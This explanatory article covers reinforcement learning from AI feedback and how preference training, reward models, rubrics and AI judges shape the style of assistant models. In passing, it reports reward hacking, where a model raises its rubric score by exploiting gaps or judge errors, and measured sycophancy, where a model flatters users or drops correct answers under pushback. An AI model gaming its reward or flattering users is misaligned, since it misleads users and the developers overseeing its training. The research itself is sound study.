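# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback and the style of assistant models

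## How assistant models learn from preferences, and what counts as a style

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using a second model's judgements of which of two answers is better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make those judgements. Developers use both methods to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant, a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude that answers questions and follows instructions. The judgements affect both the content of the answers and their style, including their length, use of lists and warmth towards the user. Many readers think they can recognise a model by its prose, and one explanation is that the model learned its recognisable habits from this feedback.

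One familiar habit is denying one thing in order to assert another, as in "it's not X, it's Y". Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation", and notes that Cicero and Quintilian already knew the figure. It has spread into business writing. The financial weekly Barron's found the phrasing in 208 corporate documents in 2025, according to Liebergall (2026) in *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it*. The Chinese equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), draws the same complaint. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found it 2.5 to 9.2 times as dense in the Chinese answers of five commercial models as in a collection of human texts.

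Boggia considers three possible origins for this habit. The web text that models learn from contains a lot of advertising copy and motivational writing, where the figure is common. People who rate answers may like it because it sounds confident. And a model writes one word at a time and cannot go back and delete, so a tendency acquired elsewhere shows up unedited. Boggia thinks the ratings probably matter most, but infers this from research on single words such as "delve", and that research left the cause open. Boggia also has no comparison of a model before and after preference training. Weighing the three origins requires knowing what each stage of training does to a model.

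### From web text to answers

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses most of the text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it, using a very large body of writing, mainly from the web. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented assistant built on the same base, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped.

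Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to answer prompts by training it to imitate good example answers, token by token, with the same prediction objective as in pretraining. Developers compute the loss only on the answers, so that the model doesn't also learn to write users' questions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models, including GPT-4o. The model learns to reproduce the mannerisms of the example answers along with their substance.

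In preference training, each label marks one complete answer as better than another, so the model also gets an example of what to avoid, whereas an SFT example only gives it a text to copy. Lambert describes preference training as largely concerned with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

RLHF and RLAIF both train on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label for the answer that the judge chose. The judge is a person in RLHF and an AI model in RLAIF, but the rest of the training process can stay the same.

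Labels exist only for the pairs that someone has judged, while training needs a verdict on millions of new answers. Developers therefore train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number, r. The standard way to connect these numbers with the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

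P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a judge prefers A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. In the second case, training changes the scores more, moving them towards each other. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

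The formula also converts a weak preference into a difference in reward. Suppose judges compare pairs of otherwise equally good answers, where one answer in each pair contains an "it's not X, it's Y" construction, and they choose that answer 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the answer with the construction about 0.2 higher. The labels don't record why the judges chose an answer, so the training process cannot distinguish a preference for the construction from a preference for something that tends to accompany it.

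A comparison of two answers also doesn't show what happens when the same device appears in all the others. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, conjecture that contrast phrases became overused because a judge may reward one in a single answer, while the harm appears only over a longer text.

### Raising the reward

Once developers have a reward model, they can use it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. The assistant writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. Because the score applies to the whole answer, a phrase that didn't help the reader can still become more probable if the rest of the answer was good.

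Pursued without limit, this would go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want and the assistant would come to exploit its errors. The usual objective therefore contains a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

Here x is the prompt, y is the assistant's answer, and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the model at the start of this stage. It is the average, over answers written by the trained model, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. The number β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 1.0 and has become twice as probable counts for about 0.93, since the logarithm of 2 is 0.69. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to its starting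 point but leaves less room to increase the reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim but doesn't train a separate reward model or sample new answers. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities are measured against those of the starting model, and β again controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that starting model.

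Lambert prints one model's replies to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" before and after preference training. The SFT version of Tülu 3 70B wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, the model gave similar information with a numbered list of five points, bold labels, a bulleted list of applications and a second numbered list of challenges. The reply was also longer, even though the developers had used a variant of DPO that corrects for length. The style changed while the underlying knowledge stayed much the same, though a single example cannot show how general this change is.

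Commercial assistants now go through many more rounds of training than this outline suggests. One common addition is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The developers of the leading models do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders can rarely tell which stage produced a habit they notice in the finished product.

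### When a habit is a tic

One has to decide whether a habit is a fault before asking what caused it. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a critical review revised in October 2026, defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or discourse pattern that is only weakly connected to what the text needs at that point. An observer must find the pattern repeatedly, either across comparable situations or within a long conversation, to establish that it is a tic. The review's taxonomy has seven categories, each with a question about context, and includes the "it's not X, it's Y" sentence under rhetorical templates.

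| Category in Wu and colleagues | What recurs | What to ask of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preference | Favourite words such as "delve" or "intricate" | Is the word commoner than in comparable human texts, and does it draw a needed distinction? |
| Stock framing | The same openings, summaries and offers of more help | Does the frame help in an answer of this length? |
| Rhetorical template | Formulaic contrasts, inflated significance, a fixed paragraph rhythm | Does the form advance the argument? |
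| Praise and validation | Routine approval of a question or plan | Does the answer also assess the plan? |
| Canned empathy | The same reassurance for different troubles | Does it address the particulars? |
| Local repetition | Repeated clauses, passages or explanations | Does the repetition teach or sum up? |
| Excessive elaboration | Preambles, headings, caveats, restatements | How much relevant information repays the reading? |

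The third column is there because counting a pattern cannot show whether its use is appropriate. A technical text has to repeat its terms, and reassurance may be right for someone who has disclosed a personal trouble. In an example from Peng and colleagues, "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful if the user has just said that a faster processor did not help. It is unneeded if nobody suspected the processor, and redundant if the answer has already ruled it out.

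Of 307 uses of the Mandarin construction in model answers, four were defective, for instance because they denied something true or attributed to someone a view they hadn't expressed. Another 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and 45.9% made a real correction. Among uses by human writers, 63.6% made a real correction, though that figure rests on only 33 cases. A filter that deleted every use of the construction would therefore remove almost as many useful sentences from the model answers as unneeded ones.

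Frequency also means little without a baseline for the genre. Boggia compared three sizes of Claude with human texts and found 33.5 emphatic corrections per 10,000 words in the models' speeches, against 14.9 in speeches by people. In informal question-and-answer writing, the models' rate was 1.3 and the human rate was 8.2. An average over all genres would have hidden both differences. The study was a small pilot, its human speeches were old ones by Lincoln, Jefferson and others, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of genres tested.

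Human baselines can also change. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research by Hiromu Yakura, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, on podcasts and academic YouTube talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses became more common in both after ChatGPT's release. Recent human language may therefore already contain some of the habit being studied, which is a reason to measure the human rate in language from before late 2022.

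How often a phrase appears is also different from how much it annoys readers. Zamaraeva and colleagues found "rather than" about seven times as often in 2026 papers on natural language processing as in papers from 2019. Two experienced researchers then labelled individual uses without knowing the year. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, and only about one in ten of those from 2026. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, but each found at least one in about half of the 2026 papers. A paper that overuses a phrase can therefore annoy a reader even when most of the individual uses are harmless.

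Wu and colleagues propose two measures: the share of answers that contain a pattern, and the share that contain at least one unwarranted use of it. If 300 of 1,000 answers contain a contrast and 120 contain one that the context did not call for, the figures are 30% and 12%. A search program can compute the first, but the second requires annotators who read the context and a check of how well they agree with each other. Comparisons on either measure have to account for answer length, since a longer answer has more room for any pattern to occur.

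Sycophancy includes agreement without grounds, disproportionate praise, unwarranted moral approval, and giving up a correct answer when the user pushes back without new evidence. Counting phrases can't reliably detect it, because a reply can open with "Great question" and then correct the user's mistake, while another can endorse a dangerous plan in one plain sentence with no stock phrase. To test for sycophancy, an evaluator has to compare what the model endorsed with what the facts or the situation warranted. On factual questions, this means recording the first answer, the user's challenge, any new evidence and the revised answer, and then separating changes towards the truth from changes away from it. Sycophancy overlaps with style when a model expresses unearned approval in the same formula every time.

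### From single habits to a signature

A stylistic signature is the set of habits that lets a reader or a program distinguish the text of one model, or one family of models, from other text. A tic is a habit that the text does not need, whether or not others share it. A sensible preference for short paragraphs is not a tic, but it could be part of a signature if other writers lacked it.

A single conspicuous phrase may reveal little about which model wrote a text. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had models write whole research papers from a title and abstract, two recent GPT models used "rather than" in every paper, and three Claude models used it in nearly every paper, at somewhat lower rates. The older GPT-4o and a small version of Tülu 3 used it in fewer than half of theirs. The phrase separates some models from others, but not OpenAI's recent models from Anthropic's. The two families do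 seem to differ when many habits and their proportions are considered together. In *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) picks out corrective contrasts in GPT, "less X, more Y" comparisons in Claude and intensifiers in Google's Gemini.

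## How an AI model's preferences are made into a training signal

An AI judge affects another model's style only through the labels or scores it contributes to training. Developers obtain these in several ways, which rely on people to different degrees. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term RLAIF for a way of training a harmless assistant without human labels about harm.

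### Constitutional AI

An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained with RLHF, often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions because raters had rewarded evasive replies. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would explain its objections. They wrote a constitution of short principles about harm, sixteen for criticising and revising answers and sixteen for comparing them, and added a few worked examples.

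The procedure starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it complied with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then ask the assistant to identify what is harmful in its reply, and it writes a critique saying that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they ask it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new reply advises against the hacking.

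The answer to each harmful prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, with a principle drawn at random for each round. People had written 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, and a model had written the rest. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep the model useful, they also included the first assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary human-written prompts. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked nearly as well.

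In the next stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model, which in the basic version is an ordinary base model, receives the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". Dividing the judge's next-token probabilities for "A" and "B" by their sum gives its preference. For example, 0.45 and 0.15 become 0.75 and 0.25.

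Bai and colleagues used these numbers as soft labels. The reward model, which they call a preference model, learns to predict a 75% chance that A wins, whereas a hard label would record only that A won. Soft labels gave much better results. In another version, the helpful assistant acted as judge and reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually picked a winner in its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that exactly fits a label of 99% must score the two responses 4.6 apart, compared with 0.41 for a label of 60%.

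Human labels still made up a large part of the data. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so the preference labels for ordinary questions reflected human taste. The rest of the process was ordinary reinforcement learning. People had also supplied the labels used to train the first assistant, whose answers went into the fine-tuning data. Because the same reward model scored every answer, a tone it learned from the AI labels could have carried over to ordinary answers, but the experiments did not test for this.

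Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, and the new assistants were almost never evasive. Part of that advantage probably arose because the crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer an explanation to an evasion, whereas the raters who produced the older human labels had chosen the less harmful reply. When trained for too long, the new assistants included stock reassurances in their answers to harmful prompts.

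### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI and human labels more directly at Google. They took existing collections of answer pairs with human labels, had a model label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The large version of Google's PaLM 2 labelled the pairs, and the smallest version was the model being trained.

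The judging prompt opens with instructions and, in some versions, worked examples. The text and two candidate answers follow, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=". Lee and colleagues converted the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" into a soft label. They repeated this with the candidates in reverse order and averaged the results, because judges tend to favour one position. If answer A receives 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its label is 0.7.

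Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge first explain which summary was better, considering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They added this explanation to the prompt and then read the probabilities. With short instructions, this raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5%. With detailed instructions, agreement reached 78.0%. An earlier estimate put agreement between human raters on this collection at 73–77%, but the figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. Worked examples did not help with summaries. Smaller judges did worse, and the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with people 62.7% of the time.

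The main results come from human evaluators who ranked answers from the finished models. The figures in brackets are estimates for answers of equal length.

| Human preference for | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| RLHF over SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

On these two tasks, evaluators had no significant preference between RLAIF and RLHF. On the harmlessness task, they rated each answer separately and found 88% of the RLAIF answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. Combining human and AI labels for summaries did not improve on human labels alone.

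Correcting for length matters most for summaries. Summaries from the SFT model averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 after RLHF and 164 after RLAIF. Human and AI labels led to almost the same increase in length, so longer output is not by itself a sign of AI feedback.

Human evaluators liked the RLHF and RLAIF summaries about equally, but Lee and colleagues found differences in the writing. RLHF summaries sometimes contained invented details, and RLAIF summaries sometimes had run-on sentences. Several RLAIF summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" although the original post had implied no such question. This resembles a verbal tic, but the researchers did not count how often it appeared. A blind rating of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence found no significant difference between the two methods. Both methods also left stray full stops and spaces at the end of summaries,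 which the researchers removed with a program before the human evaluators read them.

Lee and colleagues also tested a variant without a reward model. A reward model learns from answers that the assistant gave at the start of training, and it becomes less reliable as the assistant's writing changes. In direct RLAIF, the judge scores each new answer during training. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers take the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one:

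s = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

If the judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, the score is 7.5. The researchers rescale this score to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those of the SFT model 74% of the time, and the resulting helpful dialogue 66% of the time. In the dialogue experiment, the judge and the starting model were exactly the same model, so a model can improve, as judged by humans, by training on its own scores.

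### What later work changed

These results date from 2023–24, concern one family of models, and left open how much of the gain came from the judging itself. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examined a common recipe for open models, in which a weaker model wrote the example answers for SFT and a stronger one then judged.

In one study, researchers trained models on an AI judge's labels using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They first fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, they paired an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 or Claude chose the better one. For most base models, DPO on these pairs raised the win rate in an automated test by more than ten percentage points over supervised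 fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers.

The advantage of AI feedback disappeared when Sharma and colleagues took the example answers from GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5. For every base model they tried, a model trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts matched or beat one that had imitated GPT-3.5 and then learned from GPT-4's judgements. Adding GPT-4's feedback after training on GPT-4's answers brought no significant further gain. Most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from using a stronger model to judge answers than to write the examples.

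A weakness of the evaluation is that GPT-4 was both the judge in training and the evaluator in the test. It could have favoured models trained on its choices or models trained to write like it. Still, the experiment shows why the use of an AI judge is poor evidence of where a habit came from. If GPT-4 supplies both the example answers and the verdicts, its mannerisms can reach the new model through either, and readers can't tell which from the finished text.

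Lambert describes human labels as noisy and AI labels as biased. Human labels are inconsistent, but their errors point in many directions, while AI labels are consistent and their errors tend to point the same way. As of 2026, a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. According to Lambert, later studies got the best results by sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) also combines human and AI data, to correct the systematic errors in the AI labels.

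### Labels without a comparison

Small models are poor at judging which of two answers is better, and two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) avoided this comparison in *RLCD*. They gave a base model two versions of each prompt, one with a short description such as "harmless response" in brackets before the assistant's turn, and the other with "harmful response". The answer to the first version automatically counts as preferred. A reward model then learns from these pairs, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

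Human evaluators compared the method with RLAIF on 200 examples per task, giving the two methods scores that added up to nine. When a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced the training data, the contrasting prompts scored higher, by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. With data from a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 4.71 to 4.29 on harmlessness and 4.51 to 4.49 on helpfulness. The advantage nearly disappeared with the more capable judge, although even 30 billion parameters is small by current standards. The 7-billion-parameter model was especially poor at judging harm. A reward model trained on its labels matched human choices only 35.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

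The generating model still shapes the labels in this method, even though no model chooses between answers. Whatever that model associates with the word "helpful" appears in the preferred answers, whether or not it helps anyone. Yang and colleagues therefore worded the two prompts as similarly as possible. Their example suggests how a stylistic association might enter the labels. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, a model that had only imitated answers to the positive prompts wrote "The light bulb," while the model trained on contrasting pairs wrote a five-sentence paragraph. Readers may well have preferred the fuller reply, but the training data could not separate the value of the extra information from a preference for length.

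### Models that judge themselves

The judge can also be the model being trained. Self-Rewarding Language Models has a model score several of its own answers and turns the scores into preference pairs for DPO, according to *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025). The 2025 paper instead uses the model's own scores as the reward during reinforcement learning.

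*Position* (2026) gives the usual explanation of how a model can learn from its own judgements, which is that recognising a good answer has to be easier than writing one. This is plausible for a summary, because the model can check each statement against the original post. Style has no such source, so a model that gives a stock phrase a high probability when it writes has no outside evidence, when it judges, that readers are tired of the phrase.

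### Scoring against a written rubric

Most recent methods break the verdict into parts. A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular prompt, each with a weight. The judge considers the criteria one at a time and decides whether the answer meets them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the usual formula:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

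Some criteria describe mistakes and carry negative weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the correct fact, 3 for an explanation and 1 for engaging language, and subtracts 2 for a common error. An answer with the correct fact, engaging language and the error earns (5 + 1 − 2) / 9, or 0.44. Without the engaging language, it would earn 0.33.

Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends that they draw on expert knowledge and cover accuracy, logic, completeness, style and safety, with factual correctness weighted above clarity of style. Even with this weighting, style can decide which answers are favoured, because the usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. If every answer in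 the group meets the factual criteria, only the other criteria can separate their scores, and the difference may be a single point for engaging language.

Lambert prints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some items are easy to check, such as whether there are exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. Others concern the prose and require the answer to convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery", use engaging language that stimulates curiosity, and keep a consistent style and format. A judge can assess these only by applying its own standard of engaging prose, so the rubric narrows the question of taste without settling it.

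Models usually write the rubrics too, because each prompt needs its own. In *MatrixReward* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each query with four existing answers and wrote three to five criteria. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then scored eight new answers per query, and Qwen3-8B learned from the scores. The researchers also used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to grade the trained model's answers on four benchmarks, so a bias in its scoring would have raised both the reward and the benchmark scores.

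A model in training can also learn to satisfy the criteria without writing a better answer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that a model may raise its rubric score by exploiting gaps in the rubric or errors by the judge. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that the training loop can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring. As a precaution, the template in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) instructs the model that writes the rubric to choose criteria that an answer cannot easily meet through templates, keyword stuffing, excessive length or superficial coverage. Readers complain of similar faults in assistant prose, but a general instruction doesn't guarantee that the criteria will avoid rewarding them.

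### What developers report

Published accounts show that several companies use AI feedback, for different purposes. Anthropic stated early on that it had trained Claude with Constitutional AI, and *Claude's Constitution* presents the written principles as an alternative to values that a model picks up implicitly from large amounts of human feedback. Anthropic's statement confirms the general method for early versions of Claude but doesn't establish what share of the labels in any later version came from a model.

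The most explicit recent account is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For tasks whose answers have no simple check, DeepSeek stopped using a conventional reward model. Instead, it prepared training data with rubrics and had the model being trained evaluate answers. Reinforcement learning improved the model's judging and writing at the same time. DeepSeek reports that this required only a small, varied set of human annotations.

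The self-judging took place in specialist models for different domains, and the released model learned from more than ten of them. The released model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek calls this on-policy distillation. A preference acquired through AI feedback would reach the released model by a form of imitation, so feedback and imitation are hard to separate as sources of style in this family of models.

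Other accounts are second-hand. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained with a "Self-Critique Rubric Reward", which used pairwise comparisons against a limited set of rubrics. Lambert reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA combined human preference data with feedback from models to train its Nemotron family. He also describes a narrower use at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. For its Composer 2.5 model, a judge searched attempted solutions for common bugs and inserted hints for the model to learn from. This kind of AI feedback has little obvious connection with prose style.

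According to Lambert, models now write most example answers for SFT, but the leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Public sources, including research papers, more readily show that a developer uses AI feedback somewhere than that the feedback shaped its assistant's prose. For example, Lee and colleagues worked at Google, but their experiments with PaLM 2 do not show how Google trained its commercial assistants.

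### Where a judge's taste can enter

The wording of the judging prompt is the most visible way for style preferences to enter the training signal. For direct scoring of dialogue, Lee and colleagues told the judge to rate how helpful and honest a response was, and gave no guidance on length, format or tone. The judge still scores the whole answer, so how these features affect the score depends on the judge's own training. More detailed instructions can reduce this dependence, but their effects are uneven. In the same experiments, they improved the judge's agreement with people on summaries but made little difference for dialogue.

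Principles written about another subject can still contain stylistic preferences. Yang and colleagues reprint the principles that Bai and colleagues used to compare answers. One is to choose the answer that is more "friendly, amiable, conscientious, and socially acceptable", another is to choose the most "thoughtful, respectful and cordial" one, and a third is to avoid answers that are too preachy. Labels meant to measure harmlessness therefore also rewarded a particular manner. Bai and colleagues used this effect deliberately, rewording some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive replies.

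The choice of judge matters because judges have themselves been through preference training. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method. A judge reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches a reference label and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of the reasoning. A judge that picks the right answer because that answer sounds confident therefore gets the same reward as one that noticed the error in the other answer. If the reference labels came from people, a habit that a model learned from an AI judge may have begun with the tastes of human raters.

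Finally, a judge can only choose among the answers it receives. If both answers in a pair contain the same phrase, or neither does, the label carries no direct information about that phrase. If a model uses a phrase in a fraction p of its answers and writes the two answers independently, exactly one answer contains the phrase in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs. That is 50% of pairs for a phrase in half of all answers, but only about 4% for a phrase in 2% or 98% of answers. A judge that dislikes a nearly universal habit therefore has few chances to choose an answer without it. These fractions change when one of the answers comes from another model. Sharma and colleagues paired GPT-3.5's answers with those of the model in training, so a preferred answer could contain wording that the new model would hardly ever have produced by itself.

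## How AI judges' choices differ from people's

Lambert's contrast between noisy human labels and biased AI labels matters for style because a reward model learns from the average of many labels, and averaging reduces noise but not bias.

### Scattered and systematic error

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of equally good answers, where one answer in each pair contains an "it's not X, it's Y" phrase. Ten people label 100 pairs each. Five like the phrase and choose the answer containing it 70% of the time, while the other five dislike it and choose that answer 30% of the time. Together they choose the answer with the phrase 500 times out of 1,000, so a reward model fitted to their labels gives the phrase no extra reward.

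Suppose one AI judge labels all 1,000 pairs and likes the phrase as much as the first five people do. It chooses the phrase 700 times, which gives a reward difference of 0.85 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge's preference is no stronger than any single rater's, but it affects every pair. Another 10,000 labels from the same judge would only measure that preference more precisely.

Raters' individual quirks cancel out only where their tastes differ. If seven of the ten raters like the phrase and three dislike it, together they choose it 58% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.32. A model can therefore learn a habit from human feedback too, if enough raters share the taste behind it.

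The documentation of *AlpacaEval*, an automatic test of assistant models, reports two kinds of error, measured on about 650 prompts with four human labels each. "Variance" is how often one label differs from the most common of three others from the same source. It was 34.3% for people and 14.6% for a GPT-4 judge. "Bias" is how often a judge's most common label differs from the most common human label. It was 28.4% for GPT-4. A rule that always picks the longer answer has a variance of zero and a bias of 37.8%, so all of its error is systematic.

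A single GPT-4 label matched the human majority slightly more often than a single person's label did (69.2% versus 65.7%). When one answer was noticeably longer, GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time and people 64%. A judge can thus be a better rater than the average person and still give a large set of labels a more consistent slant. People have zero measured bias only because bias is defined here as a difference from their choices.

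*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that each judge applies its own priorities consistently. In the study, 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and empathy. The researchers estimated how much each attribute counted in each judge's overall choices. Estimates from separate halves of the data agreed closely for the same judge, with reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Between different judges, the average correlation was only 0.609. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The judges mostly agreed on individual attributes, matching on 85.9% of those comparisons even when they chose different overall winners.

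### Whether several judges cancel out

If judges have different priorities, a developer might hope to restore the cancelling by mixing them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority of 100 human labels set the right answer. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

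effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated and as one if their errors are identical. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Using models from different companies helped little, and the most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By drawing labels at random from the pooled human answers, Kohli estimates that panels of ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

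Repeated votes from one model add almost no information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between votes from copies of the same Qwen3 judge. At a correlation of 0.95, nine copies provide as much information as 1.05 independent votes.

Most of this evidence comes from questions with a right answer, so it is more direct evidence of shared mistakes than of shared taste. Kohli got a similar result, 1.99 votes, on pairs of assistant answers, but those pairs also had a known winner. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which is more relevant to taste, found that AI judges picked a clear winner about as often when human annotators were split as when they agreed, so the judges' labels hide disagreement among readers.

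### Changing one feature at a time

Style and quality tend to go together, which makes a judge's preference for style hard to measure. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by building pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Each pair consisted of the two rewrites, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

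They did this for 100 questions per feature and collected three human judgements on each pair. They tested four reward models trained on Skywork preference data, and separately prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward models scored the altered answer higher.

| Feature | The altered answer | Reward models | People |
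|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Similar content in more words | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | Lists in place of prose | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | More technical terms | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | Agreement with the user's view | Below the human rate | About 50% |
| Vagueness | Many points, little detail | About 61% | Much lower |

Across the five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was 12.6% for structure and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. The reward models were nearly indifferent to jargon, with a win rate of 47.5%, so their main error there was not penalizing it as readers did.

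The prompted judges disagreed with people most over length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models trained on preference data chose it slightly less often than people did.

Some of the conflict comes from uncertainty in the human verdicts. The published agreement rates imply that only about one in six majority verdicts on length was unanimous, compared with more than half on vagueness. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language technology. All the questions were in English, and none came from a longer conversation, where flattery could build up.

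### How a reward model exaggerates its labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of the reward models' preferences in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. In the altered pairs, the average correlation between the amount of a feature and the choice was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. They conclude that training can turn a small imbalance in the labels into a stronger bias in the model.

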